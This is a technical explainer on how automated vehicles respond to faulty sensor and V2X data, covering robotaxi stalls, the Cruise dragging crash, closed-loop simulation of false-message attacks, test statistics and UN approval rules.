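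The cars' sensors correctly detected that the lights were off, so there was no data fault. The trouble came from an extra precaution. At some junctions, a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, then waited for the answer. From about 5 p.m. there were far more requests than usual, and the answers came late. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, and Fortune (2025) described others that stopped in the middle of a junction, where drivers had to swerve around them.

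Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, nearly two per car, in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews moved the rest manually. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so it overstates the number caused by dark traffic lights. The filing counts stops rather than cars, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis.

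The people who bore the risk were mostly outside the cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives these examples:

- A stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Robotaxis got in the way of fire crews at two incidents, including the fire that caused the power cut.
- One public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. At a hearing in March 2026, a city supervisor contrasted this with the 30 seconds he said the law requires, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

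Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but the roads did not clear at once, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This makes cars more likely to drive on and should prevent many needless stops, but they will also get less help when their own judgement is wrong.

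In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who writes on automated driving, argues that a definition of the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He would not count a car as having reached that condition if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. By this standard, a car that waits at a junction for remote staff has not yet completed its fallback, even if the wait seems safe from inside the car.

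### The Cruise crash

Moving a stopped car to the side of the road to clear traffic can be dangerous, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her at 30 km/h, and its front wheel ran over her.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About 0.05 seconds later it started moving again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her for about 6 m at up to 12 km/h and came to a final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, according to the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which was compiled from the investigators' reports.

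The investigators found no failed hardware or software. Several sensors had registered signs of the woman, and a side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software misinterpreted this valid data. It did not recognise that somebody was under the car and classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over. A data error also contributed. Cruise says that, because of a mapping error, the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over from there would have achieved little or nothing.

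One of the car's protective reactions did help. When its trapped wheel began to spin, the software detected the abnormal movement and entered a degraded mode that stopped the car. Without that, the car might have continued for up to 30 m.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. In this case, they had connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over, and could see and hear what had happened. Even a 30-second wait would have exposed the car to only ten drivers in a lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, and the street's speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h). Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the designers to get cars out of the way quickly.

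Cruise changed the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a car with the new version would have stayed where it was. In an earlier version of the filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles (16 to 160 million km). California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet.

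The crash does not rule out moving a car after it first stops. On a motorway, a car with a minor fault and a clear view of the shoulder may be much safer on the shoulder than where it stopped. But before it moves, the car must be able to confirm that its path and the space beneath it are clear.

### Stops and failures to stop in 2026

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads instead of pulling over.

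One passenger said he spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides. He told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that he could not get through on the car's emergency line. Police reported no injuries, but Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions, and *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) refers to videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Getting out into fast traffic may have been more dangerous for passengers than staying in the car.

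It is unclear whether bad data played any part, because the police statement did not identify the component that failed. *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026), an article on an investor website, attributes the failure to a lost connection to Baidu's central computers, but no official finding supports that explanation. The article also reports that China stopped issuing new permits for automated driving on 29 April. If the lost connection was the cause, the cars' sensors may still have been working, and driving slowly to the edge of the road would have been a reasonable alternative to stopping in a middle lane.

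Two cases in San Francisco had causes unrelated to faulty data. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars caught in holiday traffic in July ran out of battery and blocked roads for hours. A car with an empty battery cannot drive on, so its software has to choose a stopping place while the car still has enough charge to get there.

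In November, several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Stopping at deep water is sensible for the passengers, but one car blocked an intersection. Waymo had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, 2026). It paused rides before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026), which avoids the choice between stopping in a bad place and taking a risk by driving on.

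Driving on, rather than stopping, caused the year's main dispute about freeways. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a police vehicle that was weaving across the lanes to slow traffic.

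Waymo's robotaxis reportedly did not respond properly to closed lanes and police instructions, and there is no indication of a sensor fault. By driving on, they put road workers and police officers at risk. Waymo withdrew from freeways throughout the United States and then issued a recall with a software update, which also covers intersections where a person directs traffic (Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Stopping abruptly in a freeway lane would have been a poor remedy for either problem. The cars needed to slow with the other traffic and keep out of the closed lane or stay behind the police vehicle.

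### When one fault stops many vehicles

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops in traffic once a year, for an hour. If the stops are independent, there are about three a day, and usually no car is blocking the road at any given moment. If a shared fault causes all the stops on the same evening, 1,000 cars block the roads at once. A safety assessment that multiplied the harm of one stop by the number of stops would rate the two cases as equal, because each car has the same record in both.

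Other traffic can usually drive around a single stopped car, but when many cars stop, the alternative routes are blocked too. Suppose an ambulance must pass through 20 junctions. If one junction in 1,000 is blocked, independently of the others, the ambulance has a 98% chance of a clear route. If one in 20 is blocked, the chance falls to 36%. Smith points out that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking one another, so staff may have to free them in a particular order.

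Remote help can fail in the same way. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In a hypothetical example where all 70 are on duty and each request takes one minute, they can handle 70 requests a minute. At 80 a minute, only a seventh above capacity, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, all of which may be stopped in traffic, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

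The event that stops the cars may also create an emergency in which clear roads are essential. During the San Francisco power cut, emergency calls rose about 40% above the daily average and fire department calls 58% above, according to SFMTA. An earthquake could be worse, because it might also cut the mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo attributes its stops to slow answers rather than lost connections, but a car that needs a remote answer could get none if the network failed.

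Identical software can create a shared fault even when every sensor works. If a detector wrongly rejects data in a certain kind of low sunlight, many cars may raise the same false alarm on the same evening. Similarly, in the radio channel simulated by Bello and colleagues, each added car made it more likely that all of them would miss the traffic-light messages. It may be unacceptable for a whole fleet to react at once in a way that would be acceptable for one car in a thousand.

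Fleet operators can reduce this risk by giving each car a fallback that works without a central computer or remote staff. A car that loses its connection but still has working sensors could leave the junction, turn into a quieter street and park. Operators can also install new software on a few cars first, so that an error does not reach the whole fleet at once. They can take cars off the road before an expected storm. These measures do not help a car whose own sensors have failed, but independent sensor failures rarely stop many cars at the same time.

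SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises with the city's emergency services. To judge such a plan, the city would need to know how many cars each remote assistant covers and how long stopped cars stay in the road. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose either figure at the March hearing.

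## Testing the reaction in simulation

The weaknesses of robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan showed up in live traffic. In a simulation, developers can look for such weaknesses without endangering anyone and repeat the same situation with the reaction switched on and off. The results are only useful if the simulated traffic responds to what the car does.

### Why recorded traffic cannot test a reaction

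Recordings work well for testing a detector. Engineers alter some of the recorded data, then count how many changes the detector catches and how often it flags unaltered data. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dataset, VeReMi NextGen. Its makers falsified saved messages, so they can add new kinds of false data without simulating the traffic again.

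Once the car reacts, the recording no longer matches the simulated situation. Suppose a car drove at a steady 25 m/s in the recording, with another car 25 m behind. In the test, the front car brakes at 2 m/s². The recorded follower keeps its speed and hits the front car after five seconds at a relative speed of 36 km/h, although an alert driver would have braked and lost only 3.4 m of the gap. The sensor data is also wrong, because by then the recorded camera images show the road from a point 25 m ahead of the front car.

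In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four driving programs in reconstructed scenes of real traffic, where the other vehicles either replayed their recorded movements or responded to the tested car. With replayed traffic, 195 of 656 runs included a collision that was not the tested car's fault. Almost all were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s². When the other vehicles could respond, the number of such runs fell from 195 to 9. Runs with a collision that was the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, but that difference could be chance. Replayed traffic would therefore make even gentle slowing look dangerous.

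A closed-loop test avoids this problem, because the car's reaction changes the traffic and the data the car receives next. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) is only partly closed-loop, because it simulates the tested car's sensor data but replays recorded movements for all the other cars. The camera images therefore change when the car reacts, but the driver behind does not respond. Recorded movements have the advantage of being real, whereas simulated drivers can behave unrealistically, and Li and colleagues did not check theirs against real driving.

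The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that tests on recordings and closed-loop tests can also rank the same driving programs differently. A recording tests a program in situations that a competent driver got into, while a closed-loop test includes situations caused by the program's own mistakes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that recordings cannot be used to measure recovery, which matters for any car that has to return to normal driving after an alarm.

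### How a closed-loop test works

Gaber and colleagues connected a traffic simulator, SUMO, to a network simulator, ns-3. Their test repeats this loop:

1. SUMO sets the position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle.
2. The test software alters the data in some vehicles' outgoing messages, or holds messages back.
3. The network simulator delivers the messages over a simulated radio channel.
4. The receiving car's software decides whether to change speed, and the test software records the decision and the message behind it.
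5. SUMO moves the car according to the chosen command.
6. The other vehicles respond to the car's new position, and later messages describe the changed traffic.

The simulation advances a tenth of a second at a time, so an hour of traffic takes 36,000 steps. It records each vehicle's true state separately from the state the vehicle reported, so researchers can trace a collision back through the command and the decision to a particular message.

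In a closed-loop simulation, the car's reaction can prevent the situation that the test was meant to create. If a pedestrian steps out at a fixed time and the car has already slowed for an earlier alarm, the pedestrian may have crossed before the car arrives, and the car passes the test without facing the planned encounter. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes software that adjusts the timing and routes of other road users so that the encounter still happens. It also scores whether the encounter took place separately from how the car behaved. These adjustments make it harder to compare two runs, though, because the other road users no longer follow the same plan in both.

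### What 76 kinds of false message did to traffic

Gaber and colleagues built 76 kinds of altered message in nine groups, based on the European formats. They simulated 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 sent false data in the attack cases. The tested reactions controlled another 150, using three applications:

- one that sets the car's speed from the reported movement of the vehicle ahead
- one that responds to warnings of emergency braking
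- one that responds to possible collisions at junctions

If several applications requested a speed at once, emergency braking had priority, followed by the junction warning. Each of the eleven cases covered one hour of traffic. One had no false messages, nine covered one group each, and one combined all nine groups. The last column of the table shows the number of collisions in which at least one vehicle was following a command based on false data at the time.

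| False data | Collisions | Involving a command based on false data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| Speed | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and non-existent vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Heading | 75 | 0 |
| Position | 74 | 1 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 66 | 0 |
| Excessive number of messages | 65 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 62 | 3 |
| Repeated or outdated messages | 61 | 0 |
| Messages aimed at safety applications | 60 | 1 |
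| All nine groups | 66 | 7 |

Only false speed reports clearly increased the number of collisions. If collisions occur independently, two one-hour runs with an expected 66 collisions each will typically differ by about 11 through chance. The other changes, from six fewer to ten more, are within that range. With false speed reports there were 39 more collisions, over three times the typical chance difference.

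With all nine groups combined, collisions stayed at 66, but close encounters, in which the time to collision (TTC) falls below 1.5 seconds, rose from 794 to 859. By the same rough calculation, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 40, so the increase of 65 is suggestive but not conclusive. False vehicle dimensions gave almost the same result, with 66 collisions and 861 close encounters.

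All the groups together did less harm than false speed reports alone, probably because the number of attackers stayed the same. If the 374 attackers were spread evenly over the 76 kinds of message, only about 34 of them sent false speed data in the combined case. The junction application acted on false data 3,750 times in the speed case and 164 times in the combined one.

The records show that in one of the collisions, a stationary car reported a speed of 166 km/h. The car behind was almost at a standstill, but its software treated the way ahead as clearing and requested a speed of 65 km/h. Two seconds later, it hit the stationary car at 24 km/h.

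False data can also spread through honest messages. In the combined case, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and car A behind it began to move. Car A's next message truthfully described this movement. About a second after the false report, car B received the honest message and also started to accelerate. A detector in car B would have found nothing wrong with the message, because car A really was moving. Excluding the attacker would not have helped either, because car B's commands were by then based on messages from car A. Edited recordings cannot reproduce this chain, because car A sends the honest message only after reacting to the false one.

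These figures are a poor guide to how often real cars would crash. Even without false messages, there was one collision for every 28 vehicles, far more than on real roads. One probable reason is that the researchers switched off SUMO's safe-speed check for the controlled cars while their applications were giving commands. That check, or a working radar, would probably have kept the car from driving into the stationary one. The researchers also switched off message security, so the results do not show which attacks certificates would have stopped. They used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds (the starting values for the simulation's random choices), so they did not measure how much the totals vary from run to run.

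The simulation also had no detector for false data, so the controlled cars acted on whatever they received. The study therefore measures the harm from trusting false data, but not how much of that harm a cautious state or a degraded mode would prevent.

### Why each run needs a matched baseline

A crash during a run with false data may have had another cause. In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check for this by simulating an invisible copy of the car, which runs the same software on the same route but receives true data. They attribute a failure to the false data only if the original car breaks the safety rule and the copy does not. In 60 of 112 scenes, the car made at least one decision while its information was wrong, but the wrong information caused a failure in only one. Most of those scenes had no deliberate fault, so the result does not show that faults are harmless. Still,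 counting every scene with wrong information as a failure would greatly overstate the number of failures.

An invisible copy costs little to simulate, but nobody brakes for it, so it cannot show how a reaction affects the driver behind. For that, a developer needs complete runs with the same starting traffic and random seeds:

- sound data
- bad data with the reaction switched off
- bad data with the reaction switched on

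The harm from the bad data is the difference between the first two runs, and the benefit of the reaction is the difference between the last two. Gaber and colleagues left the vehicle reactions on in all eleven cases, so they can use their baseline only to measure harm. The developer measures the harm from a false alarm by comparing two runs with sound data, one with the alarm and one without. Once the car reacts, the traffic in the two runs begins to diverge, so a single pair is weak evidence. Bello and colleagues therefore used many pairs in their study of stopping and driving on.

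The developer also has to check that the fault can affect a decision. In a separate set of 50 fault scenarios, Wu and colleagues at first found only seven where the fault caused a failure. The simulated software usually detected or tolerated missing and late messages, but wrong data that looked fresh was more likely to change what the car did. In one scenario, a false traffic-light state began only after the car had decided to stop. Changing the timing and other details raised the number of failures to 32, although part of this search used a simplified simulator.

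Testers can use limits on the age of data to help choose which fault to simulate. Wu and colleagues allow traffic-light data to be up to one second old and data about a crossing vehicle up to half a second old. At ten messages a second, losing two in a row would not reach either limit, so passing such a test would reveal very little about how the car reacts to outdated data.

### A test matrix

The matrix below lists six tests of a reaction, all based on the same situation. A car is travelling at 90 km/h with another car one second (25 m) behind it. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and can brake at 6 m/s². When the front car's long-range sensor fails, its remaining sensors cover 75 m of road, so it should slow to 71 km/h. In the tests with a hazard, a stopped vehicle is 250 m ahead when the sensor fails. The limits are illustrative, and a shuttle with standing passengers would need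 lower ones.

| Test | What happens | Safety measures | Comfort measures | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarm | Sensor fails, alarm after 0.5 s, hazard ahead | Distance left after stopping, lowest TTC behind | Peak deceleration, jerk | Stops before the hazard at 4 m/s² or less, TTC behind stays above 1.5 s |
| False alarm | Sensor works, 5 s alarm, clear road | Gap lost behind, lowest TTC behind | Peak deceleration, jerk, time lost | Brakes at 2 m/s² or less, gap behind shrinks by less than 5 m, delay below 5 s |
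| Missed anomaly | Sensor fails, no alarm, hazard ahead | Distance left, speed of any impact | Peak deceleration, jerk | Stops before the hazard, no rear crash with a two-second gap |
| Late alarm | Alarm 5 or 6 s after the failure, hazard ahead | Speed when the hazard comes into view, lowest TTC behind | Peak deceleration, jerk | Same as for a true alarm |
| Intermittent fault | Sensor fails for 1 s in every 4 s, clear road | Number of times the driver behind brakes, lowest TTC behind | Number of speed changes, jerk | Slows once and stays slow until the data has been sound for 10 s |
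| Recovery | Sensor works again after 20 s, clear road | Speed compared with the trusted distance, gap behind | Acceleration, jerk, time to regain speed | Waits for 10 s of sound data, accelerates at 1 m/s² or less, regains 90 km/h within 20 s of the repair |

The late-alarm test shows how late the alarm can come before the car has to brake much harder. Suppose the car slows at 2 m/s² after the alarm and needs half a second to brake harder once the hazard is visible. With a prompt alarm, that harder braking has to reach 3.0 m/s². The figure is almost the same when the alarm comes five seconds after the failure, because the car still has 50 m to slow down before the hazard comes into view. It rises to 3.8 m/s² after six seconds and 4.6 m/s² after seven, close to the 5.0 m/s² needed with no alarm.

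When the detector misses an anomaly, braking alone cannot protect everyone. The car must brake at 5.0 m/s² or more to stop before the hazard, but an alert driver one second behind can avoid hitting it only if it brakes at no more than about 4.8 m/s². The pass condition therefore allows a two-second gap. The developer should still run the test with a one-second gap and record the impact speed, because the collision is part of the harm that a better detector would prevent.

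A car must pass all six tests with the same settings. If a developer makes the software wait for more alarms before reacting, the car will handle false alarms better and late alarms worse. A car that never returned to normal speed could pass every test that includes a hazard but would fail the recovery test. Zhang and colleagues also recommend long simulated sequences to check recovery after an outage and the stability of repeated interventions. A ten-second test could end before the car had sped up and braked again.

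### What near misses leave out

Crashes are rare, so developers often count near misses or hard braking instead. These surrogate safety measures can mislead when a reaction turns crashes into near misses. Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, simulated a car at a junction with a poor view while another vehicle ignored the traffic signal. They ran 50 tests with only the car's own sensors and 50 with added data about hidden road users, using matched random seeds.

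| | Own sensors only | With additional data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 39 | 20 |
| Near misses (TTC below 3 s) | 7 | 28 |
| Total | 46 | 48 |

The additional data almost halved the number of collisions but quadrupled the number of near misses, and the total of the two hardly changed. Counting only near misses would therefore make the junction look more dangerous with the additional data. Post-encroachment time is also difficult to compare, because Ito and Azumi could calculate it for only 35 runs without the additional data and 47 with it.

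Some of the remaining collisions happened because the car slowed for a distant vehicle and a nearer one hit it from the side. The simulated vehicles never gave way, so real drivers might have avoided some of these crashes. Even so, a cautious reaction can add risk, because a car that slows down spends longer in places where others can hit it.

TTC also misses some dangers. Two cars at 90 km/h only 5 m apart have no TTC because the distance between them is not shrinking, yet the driver behind could not avoid a crash if the front car braked hard. A test should record the time gap as well. For crashes, it should record the impact speed, since a collision count gives a bump at 5 km/h the same weight as an impact at 50 km/h.

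There is no agreed time to collision (TTC) below which an encounter counts as dangerous. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, note that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that the relationship between near misses and crashes varies with the road and the way researchers count. They consider surrogate measures reliable for ranking encounters by severity, but not for estimating crash risk. A drop in close encounters from 800 to 400 therefore does not show that a reaction halves the number of crashes.

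They also warn that simulators seldom produce the combinations of conditions that lead to serious crashes. Suppose a slippery road, poor visibility and a slow driver each occur in 1% of runs. If the simulator chooses them independently, all three coincide in one run in a million. On real roads the combination is more common, because heavy rain both makes the road slippery and reduces visibility. A developer can include the combination deliberately, but must allow for how often it really occurs when estimating the overall risk.

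### How many runs without a failure are enough

The model checker used on the two-channel car examined every state its model could reach, but a simulation covers only the cases somebody runs. A series of successful runs can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the chance of failure in each run is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

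(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a car passes the false-alarm test 3,000 times without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If each car has one such false alarm every 1,000 km, a failure rate below 0.1% means false alarms cause fewer than one failure per million kilometres.

To reduce the limit to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 successful runs. These would take one computer 35 days at 100 seconds a run, which is roughly how long Ito and Azumi's simulations took. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 47,000 runs in total. If the developer changes the software to correct the failure, the count should start again, because the earlier runs tested a different reaction. Hasan and colleagues made ten runs for each setting of their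 cautious state. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The same calculation gives very long distances on real roads. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, based on a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. To demonstrate a death rate no higher than that, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (440 million km) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

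The rule assumes that the runs are independent, which they are not when one scenario is repeated 3,000 times with tiny changes. It also assumes that cases occur as often in the test as on the road, which is not true of a set of deliberately difficult cases. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show how to correct for this difference in frequency. The developer estimates the failure rate for each type of scenario, multiplies it by that type's share of real driving, and adds the results. If a reaction fails in 2% of late-alarm cases and these make up 1 in 10,000 driving situations, they contribute two failures per million situations.

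Running more simulated tests cannot correct an inaccurate simulator. In a worked example by the same researchers, 17 of 500 road tests end in a near miss (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated tests (2.3%). The researchers require 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points, but the data gives only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises the confidence to 91%, still too low. The simulator passes only after its developers make it more realistic and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%. Even then, similar near-miss rates do not show that the simulator reproduces the failures that occur on the road.

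## Tests with real vehicles and the evidence needed for approval

A simulated car brakes as its model predicts, so developers need tests with a real car to find out where the model is wrong. Suppose a simulated car stops from 90 km/h in 52 m by braking at 6 m/s². If the real car's brakes take an extra 0.3 seconds to respond and a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the real car needs 70 m to stop.

Sensors and radio links also behave differently outside a simulator. In the Keio motorway study, simulated sensors failed completely, but a real lidar that is dirty may still detect a white van and miss a dark car. The sender's computer, a roadside unit and the receiver's signature check each delay a radio warning, and a road test measures the total delay. Passengers are even harder to model. The comfort studies showed that people judge the same braking differently in a real car and in a moving simulator.

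Track tests are too slow and expensive to reveal rare failures. Thirty successful stops in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Track tests are mainly useful for checking the assumptions behind thousands of simulated runs.

### Five scenarios at an intersection

The SECREDAS project tested responses to false data at an intersection in Helmond, the Netherlands. The site had a roadside camera, controllable traffic lights and a roadside unit that exchanged messages with the test vehicles. The table summarises the five scenarios that van der Ploeg and colleagues describe.

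| False data | How the software detected it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside data about a pedestrian or cyclist | The car compared it with its own sensors | Warning on displays in a second car and at the roadside |
| A hijacked car's report that it is stopping for a red light | Receivers checked its messages against each other and against sensor data | Warning to other drivers, request for flashing red or orange lights |
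| A broadcast that every traffic light is green | Software found green signals for conflicting directions | Warning to nearby road users, request for flashing lights |
| The hijacked car's report again, with a pedestrian crossing | The roadside unit compared it with camera data | Warning on the pedestrian's device, request for a red light |
| Altered images from a car's own camera | A second program monitored the image-recognition software | Warning to others, and the car deletes its certificates |

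In the first scenario, the car used the Kalman-filter method that had detected 72% of faults in simulation. The field tests were functional demonstrations and provide no comparable detection rate. The researchers left measuring the effect on safety to future work.

For the hijacked car, the design runs five kinds of check on each message. It first checks basic security, then the radio signal, then looks for implausible values within the message and contradictions with the sender's earlier messages. Finally, it compares the content with the car's own sensors and with what other senders report. For example, it looks for two senders claiming the same position, or a sender reporting no connected vehicle where the car's own sensors detect one. The second contradiction can also arise innocently if a lorry blocks the sender's view.

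The pedestrian carried a smartphone and an ultra-wideband tag, a short-range radio device that gives a precise position. Precision matters because a person waiting at the kerb is only a step or two from the road. The phone calculated whether a collision was possible and, if so, warned the pedestrian.

Unlike the other checks, the camera detector measured activity in every layer of the neural network that labels the image, then used a simple classifier to decide whether the pattern was abnormal. Van der Ploeg and colleagues argue that this makes deception harder, because a false image would have to mislead both the network and the detector.

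### Why these tests reveal little about an automatic stop

All five responses included a warning, and three also tried to change the traffic lights. A driver remained responsible for safety throughout, and the researchers propose the methods as driver assistance. The tests show that a warning can arrive in time to be shown to people, but not how an automated car should brake after receiving it.

At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts to a warning after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 37 m to stop. Software that reacts in half a second needs 23 m with the same braking. But it would also brake for false warnings, which a driver can ignore after looking at the road.

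Changing the traffic lights in response to a single false alarm can disrupt the whole intersection, because everyone approaching it loses the normal signals. In the scenario with false green signals, the researchers also could not guarantee that the lights would change on request, because the attacker might control them.

Deleting the car's certificates after a camera attack protects other vehicles, because they no longer trust its messages, but it does not improve the car's own perception. If the alarm was false, other vehicles also lose a reliable source of data. For attacks on a car's internal network, van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest reduced operation with a lower speed limit as a possible next step. Shutting down the network is not an option because the car needs it to drive.

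In some later tests, the vehicle could react. The VW ID.3 in the German car park made emergency stops, and a one-tenth-scale vehicle widened its gap when the radio delay grew. Both reactions worked on real hardware, but neither setting resembles a motorway. A stop from 90 km/h takes 36 times the braking distance of a stop from 15 km/h, and a small vehicle does not have a car's tyres, brakes or passengers.

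A more informative track test would repeat the failed-sensor case from the simulation matrix. The car would approach a soft dummy vehicle at 90 km/h, with a remotely driven car following. Engineers would record when the fault began, when the alarm came, when the brakes responded and when the car stopped. From these times, they could tell whether a long stopping distance came from the detector, the decision software or the brakes. An accelerometer at the seat could record the deceleration and jerk, and the gap to the following car would show how the stop affected the traffic behind.

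### Two UN texts for two systems of approval

A manufacturer needs more than successful tests to get an automated vehicle approved. UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 contain closely related requirements but belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is designed for type approval, in which an authority assesses a vehicle type before it goes on sale. The global regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

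In June, UN News expected Regulation 185 to enter into force in about a month, but the objection period runs until the end of January 2027. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object by then, according to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026). Otherwise it takes effect on adoption.

Each member country should next start a process to adopt all or part of the global regulation, or explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises UN working papers, gives July 2027 as the end of the comment period.

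Both texts depend less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's management system, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. This approach gives the assessor much more to judge, but it makes sense for suspect data because no list of tests could include every fault in every kind of traffic.

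### How the evidence fits together

Auditors examine a company's safety management system, the procedures it uses to identify risks, assign responsibility for them and check its own work throughout a vehicle's life. For example, if a software update changes the alarm threshold, the system should ensure that engineers repeat the affected false-alarm tests before the update reaches any cars.

The safety case is the argument that a particular automated driving system is safe enough. As Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains, it consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For a car that loses its long-range sensor at 90 km/h, part of it might look like this:

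- **Claim:** the car can stop before any stationary vehicle once it has adapted to the failure.
- **Argument:** the remaining sensors cover 75 m, and the car slows to 71 km/h, from which it can stop within that distance by braking at 3 m/s².
- **Evidence:** measurements of the sensors' range in rain, simulated failures in varied traffic, and stops on a track.

The argument depends on the brakes acting within half a second. If the track tests showed a delay of one second, the car would need about 85 m to stop and the claim would be false at that speed. The manufacturer would then have to lower the car's speed limit, make it brake harder or fit a better sensor.

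Simulations count as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that they are credible. An amendment to the global regulation, submitted in June for the vote, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For instance, if every simulated driver reacts within 1.5 seconds, the results cannot support a claim about distracted drivers.

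Manufacturers combine simulation with tests on tracks and roads, and the assessor may run confirmatory tests. Under guidance proposed in July, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the manufacturer would repeat the confirmatory tests if they appeared to show a violation. If the result was the same, the manufacturer would develop a remedy and provide evidence that it works. Otherwise, the manufacturer and assessor would discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

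This procedure suits a repeatable fault better than an intermittent one. Suppose a car fails to slow in one out of ten sensor failures, and the assessor happens to observe one of those cases. If the manufacturer repeats the test three times, the car has a 73% chance of passing every time. Three passes would therefore not justify dismissing the assessor's finding, and both sides would need to repeat the test enough times to estimate the failure rate.

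An independent assessor matters because the manufacturer chooses the claims and most of the evidence. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent review a safety case could become a documentation exercise. It also pointed out that the required safety level, that of a "competent and careful human driver", needs objective measures. It isn't obvious which human driver to compare with a car whose lidar has failed. The closest is perhaps a driver who has just entered thick fog, who would normally slow down without stopping in the lane.

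### What manufacturers must show about failures

The June amendment to the global regulation also asks manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures. GlobalAutoRegs lists fallback, redundancy, a diversity of systems and the removal of automated functions as possible elements of that response. These closely match the reactions discussed earlier. A second radar provides redundancy, a lidar that can replace a camera adds diversity, and a degraded mode removes functions.

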